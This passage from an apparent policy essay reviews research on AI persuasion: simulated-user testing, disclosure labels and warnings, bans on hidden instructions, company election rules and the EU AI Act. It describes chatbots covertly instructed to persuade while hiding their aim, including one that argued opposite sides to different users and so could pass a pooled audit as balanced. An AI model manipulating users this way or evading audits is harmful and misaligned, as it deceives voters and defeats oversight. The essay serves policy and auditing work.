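Testing only the people whose attitudes are easiest to change may not be enough, because the worst case for attitudes may not be the worst case for behaviour. In the petition experiments, for example, AI won signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause. A test with only undecided participants could miss a model that is good at getting committed people to act. Laboratory tests may also miss a model's worst behaviour, because they have ethical limits and try only a few instructions. And DeepMind's threshold concerns severe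 harm, which depends on how many people a model could influence as well as how far it can move the most persuadable. Developers should therefore publish both the largest effect they find and an estimate for a realistic population.

### Can simulated users replace people?

Simulated users would avoid much of the cost and most of the ethical problems of testing on real people. One language model plays a person with a given opinion, a second tries to persuade it, and often a third judges whether the attempt worked. A developer could run thousands of these conversations overnight, including ones too harmful to try on people.

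But models don't change their minds the way people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the mind of the post's author and the other hadn't. Eight models, playing the author, judged each reply. They were wrong about 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

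Some models rejected many of the arguments that had persuaded the real author, while others accepted many that hadn't. Overall, they gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, so a test with simulated users could underestimate a chatbot that manipulates people through their emotions. However, the models had little information about the author beyond a single post, and another person might not have predicted the author's response much better. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with the authors, so adding more models to a test won't necessarily make it more accurate.

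Giving the simulated person a detailed background helps somewhat. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) wrote 1,000 characters whose opinions come from particular experiences. For example, two people may both find camping exhausting, one because the tent leaked and the other because she had to do all the shopping and cooking. A better tent might persuade only the first. When the model was given complete backgrounds, 85% of the personal details that characters mentioned matched their descriptions, compared with 63% when it was given only their basic identity and initial view.

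The scores still depended heavily on the simulation. DeepSeek wrote all the persuasive messages. Using its simplest method, it succeeded with 20% of the characters when DeepSeek also played them, 25% when GPT-5 nano did, and 5% when a Qwen model did. On three other sets of simulated people, the same method succeeded 65–99% of the time, though those tests also used different definitions of success. A developer can't use any of these figures to estimate what share of real people a model would persuade. But the three persuasion methods ranked in the same order whichever model played the characters, so simulations may be better at comparing methods than at measuring their effect.

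DeepMind's own results show a similar problem with counting attempts at manipulation. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the share of Gemini's messages that contained manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it wasn't. They think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. But the most common techniques were the same, so the simulation gave a fair idea of which techniques the model would use, though not of how often it would use them.

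Simulated users are particularly unsuited to testing which attitudes resist persuasion. DeepMind instructed some of its simulated users to challenge the AI's suggestions and others to accept them readily. If the resistant ones change their minds less, this mainly shows that the model playing them followed its instructions. A developer who made simulated users resist whenever an issue touched their values would be assuming the result the test was supposed to check.

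Developers could reasonably use simulated users to search for dangerous instructions and unusual tactics, then test the worst of them on people, within ethical limits. They could also learn how far to trust a simulation by publishing its predictions before a human study and comparing them with the results. The simulation would need to predict which participants are persuaded, which are unmoved and which become surer of their original view, because it can get the average right while being wrong about all three.

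## Which limits on deployment does the evidence support?

Governments and AI companies can limit persuasive AI by telling users more about it, restricting how it writes, or banning some uses. A good limit would weaken manipulation but not honest argument, and help most with the attitudes that change most easily. Few experiments measure both, but several recent ones on labels and warnings come close.

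### Does it help to know you're talking to an AI?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested what such a label does to persuasion. Their 1,500 UK participants each talked to a chatbot that they knew came from a campaign promoting a policy. It had instructions to persuade them with facts and to hide that goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the information on the screen differed:

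| What participants saw | Rise in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| The EU's "AI generated" label, before and during the conversation | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label made practically no difference, and the results rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants noticed the label, since 98% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information. Even without a label, at least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI.

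Showing people the AI's aim and instructions roughly halved the shift in their attitudes. They thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier.

Up to half of this chatbot's influence was manipulation, judging by the gap between informed and uninformed users. The true share may be lower, because the informed users also read that the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal. Such an instruction would make any persuader look dishonest, so some users may have dismissed true facts. Researchers could check this by testing a chatbot that states its aim openly and has no such instruction.

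Disclosure's protection applies mainly to loosely held views. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose their 60 issues because people had proved persuadable on them, and even the least persuadable of the 60 was more persuadable than about two thirds of the original pool. On average, participants rated their issue's importance at about 43 out of 100. Disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.2 points on the less persuadable half of the issues and 7.6 points on the rest. It may work differently on convictions, but people need the protection more for their loosely held views.

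Disclosure depends on whoever runs the chatbot telling the truth. A company that secretly instructs its assistant to promote a policy won't disclose the instruction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor but don't cover chatbots. People may also learn to ignore such notices in everyday use, whereas participants in the experiment had to keep the card open for ten seconds.

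### Warnings that don't rely on the company's honesty

A general warning could appear on any chatbot, regardless of what its owner discloses. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. They then talked to an AI that tried to change their view of housing policy or of one of 15 other political questions, such as whether the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties.

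Warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 60). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference, so people may only need to know that a chatbot could have an agenda. The warnings didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

The 48% figure may overstate the benefit of warnings. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the attitudes of people who saw no warning changed by 8.4 points, and warnings reduced that change by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two calculations weight topics and experiments differently, so the benefit in a typical conversation is uncertain.

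### Warnings can also weaken accurate information

Someone who becomes more suspicious of AI may also reject a true correction. Orchinik and Rand didn't test this, but DiGiuseppe and Robison ran a similar test in *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view most academic economists hold.

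Warning people that the model was biased against their party made its corrections of their misconceptions 23–28% less effective. The share of people who abandoned their misconception entirely fell proportionally more, from 34% without a warning to 22% with the stronger version, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party.

The warnings used real facts and photographs that were irrelevant to whether the economics was right. A politician who dislikes what an accurate chatbot tells voters could use the same method. The stronger warning also made people slightly less willing (by 0.20 SD) to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

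Another group read only that AI systems can still be biased despite their developers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities. This warning had no detectable effect, which seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's result. One explanation is that their warning was about motives rather than imperfections, and people may discount a persuader with an agenda more than one that sometimes makes mistakes. The experiments also used different topics and models, so confirming this explanation would require a direct comparison.

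How much useful influence a warning removes depends on where it appears. Suppose a general-purpose assistant has 100 conversations that would each move someone by 10 points. In 95 of them the assistant gives accurate, balanced information, and in 5 it follows a hidden agenda. A warning that halves every effect would prevent 5 × 5 = 25 points of manipulation but remove 95 × 5 = 475 points of useful influence. On a chatbot built to persuade, the same warning would remove much less useful influence. It therefore makes more sense to require disclosure wherever a chatbot has instructions to persuade than to put a permanent warning on every assistant.

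### Should chatbots be slower and briefer?

In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its lead over coached human debaters when it had to match a human's message length and response speed. A legal limit on length and speed would therefore probably reduce AI's persuasiveness, without relying on anyone to read a notice.

But limiting the length of responses would be a poor way to target manipulation. A chatbot can describe an invented hospital study in 50 words, while an honest answer about a pension may need several hundred. The people whose views change most easily often know little about the subject, so they also have the most to gain from a full explanation.

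A limit would also make little difference to text messages, which are already short. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate political candidates and hold personalised conversations with thousands of potential voters at once. The bots could wait a minute before each reply and still reach as many people.

### Can a ban on hidden instructions be enforced?

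A ban on secret political instructions would suppress very little legitimate argument, because a company could still argue for a policy openly. Some evidence also suggests that such instructions increase a model's influence on voters. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that discussing a policy with a model moved voters 3.5 percentage points towards the model's political position. The same models had no detectable effect without steering. Other studies have found that opinions change even when a model has no instruction to persuade, so a ban wouldn't remove all of AI's influence.

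A ban might have little benefit, because eight weeks of covert hints changed views on basic income very little. The best argument for a ban is that it would place almost no burden on honest companies and also cover more forceful attempts at persuasion.

Enforcement is harder, but Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same prompts repeatedly and check whether its answers become more political. Sometimes the change is obvious without an audit, as in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

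Subtle instructions are harder for an audit to detect. The covert chatbot in the basic income experiment brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If an auditor's prompts triggered a mention equally often, she would need about 87 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.966⁸⁷ ≈ 0.95), and many more to show a slant. She would also have to suspect that basic income was the topic to check.

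Worse, this chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. An auditor who pooled its answers would have found arguments on both sides and might have called it balanced. To catch this, auditors need to use test accounts with different political views and a history of use, and compare answers between accounts as well as over time.

Companies have published some material that auditors could use. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude treats views from across the political spectrum equally well. A model that defends one side at length and gives the other a single sentence scores badly. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%. The prompts are public, so outsiders can rerun the test, but companies can also prepare for it. Balanced answers can also still be wrong. Independent auditors should therefore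 keep some of their prompts secret and check facts as well as balance.

### What companies forbid campaigns to do

OpenAI restricts political campaigning based on its scale. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits using its models to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users can't build a campaign chatbot for the public or write different messages for different groups of voters, even if a person reviews each message. They can still summarise polls or draft a speech for someone to deliver. OpenAI also refuses political advertisements on its platform, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

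Anthropic restricts deception instead. It bans deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and false information about voting, but allows people to use its models to write legitimate campaign material. It tested two Claude models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, and they responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. In longer simulations of covert influence operations, with tactics such as fake personas, they responded appropriately 90–94% of the time.

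Anthropic's rule would not prevent most political persuasion, since models in DeepMind's policy study persuaded about equally well with and without instructions to manipulate. That is a fault only if honest persuasion by AI is itself a problem. OpenAI's rule would prevent more persuasion, but it would also restrict people with a legitimate case to make. A residents' group that can't afford staff is not allowed to use OpenAI's models to answer voters' questions about a ballot measure, while a rich opponent can hire canvassers.

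Campaigns can avoid both policies by switching to another provider or by downloading a model and running it themselves. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that xAI had no clear election policy. Shortly before the midterms, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of campaigns were using AI to text voters, in some cases to change their minds.

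Election policies also leave out much of what persuasive AI can do. They don't apply to someone who uses a chatbot to sell an overpriced pension, because that isn't campaigning for a candidate, party or ballot measure.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers manipulation on any subject. It bans an AI system only if all of the following apply:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
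- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans exploiting people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

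The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines that month, but they don't bind the courts. Under the guidelines, open persuasion that respects people's autonomy is lawful, and whether harm is significant depends on how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are. Regulators don't have to prove that a company intended the harm.

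A regulator could use the disclosure experiment to argue that a chatbot impaired people's decisions. If users' attitudes shift half as much once they know the chatbot's aim, hiding the aim probably mattered. Proving that this changed people's decisions is harder when the average effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point change in a close vote, researchers would need about 39,000 users of the altered chatbot and 39,000 users of a normal one. A regulator couldn't easily run that experiment after an election, although the company might have the data.

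Even then, it is unclear whether a changed vote counts as significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions physical and psychological health and financial interests in particular. This list does not exclude other harms, but a voter who chose a different candidate has no injury or financial loss to show.

A small average effect is less of an obstacle when the harm is financial. Suppose 100,000 savers ask an assistant about pensions, and a hidden instruction leads 1% of them to choose a fund that costs them €4,000 more over their lifetimes. The average loss is only €40 per user, but 1,000 people lose €4,000 each, or €4 million in total. The ban therefore seems better suited to financial and medical manipulation than to elections.

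### Where does protection matter most?

The case for limits is strong for little-known ballot measures. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, AI moved opinion on the psychedelics measure about eight times as far as opinion on the presidential candidates. Voters also seem to seek AI's help with such decisions. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), most people who asked Claude about the election wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they relied on chatbots for races with little news coverage.

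Exposure also rises just before the vote. On Election Day, over 5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, about ten times the share in late September. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates how often people asked for voting advice in September, but that estimate is based on only about 25 conversations in a sample of 250,000, so it is a poor guide to the final days.

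There is a similar case for limits on AI advice about financial and medical choices, because people often can't check the facts and a single decision may be hard to reverse. In DeepMind's finance study, 62% of people who initially preferred another fund switched to the one the AI favoured, even when it had been instructed not to deceive them. Requiring assistants to disclose who pays them to recommend a product would address this without stopping them from giving advice.

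Limits are less urgent for new policy questions unless a vote is near. People are easily persuaded on these questions, but most of the effect is likely to fade within months, and people will usually hear other arguments in the meantime.

There is a good case for protecting famous, closely fought elections instead. Here is an invented comparison, in which 10% of voters in each contest ask a slanted chatbot for advice:

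| | Ballot measure | Senate race |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those voters who switch sides | 10% | 1.5% |
| Change in the margin (pp) | 2 | 0.3 |
| Margin without the chatbot (pp) | 12 | 0.2 |
| Does the result change? | No | Yes |

Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. The chatbot is almost seven times as persuasive on the ballot measure as on the Senate race, but it changes only the Senate result. A Senate seat may also matter more than the measure.

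A close Senate race already has some protection against slanted chatbots, because voters hear from both parties, journalists check claims, and each campaign has a reason to look for such chatbots. A county ballot measure may have none of these protections. Rules against hidden instructions can cover both kinds of contest with little extra work. But auditors have limited time, and they could do the most good by testing chatbots on obscure measures after the ballot text is public and before voting starts.

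Restricting chatbots on the topics where people are most persuadable can also suppress legitimate argument. People change their minds easily about an obscure ballot measure partly because they know little about it, so honest information helps them most there. If chatbots refused to discuss such measures, voters would have to rely on the ballot wording or on leaflets from whoever could afford them. A better safeguard is to let chatbots explain the arguments on both sides, cite sources and give a recommendation only when someone asks for one.

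Governments may also abuse the power to decide which chatbots are manipulative. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that President Trump has often called AI "woke" and has issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. A ban on biased answers would let whoever is in office define bias. A rule requiring companies to disclose their instructions and sponsors would leave less room for abuse, because a regulator could check whether the disclosure was true without judging the chatbot's politics.
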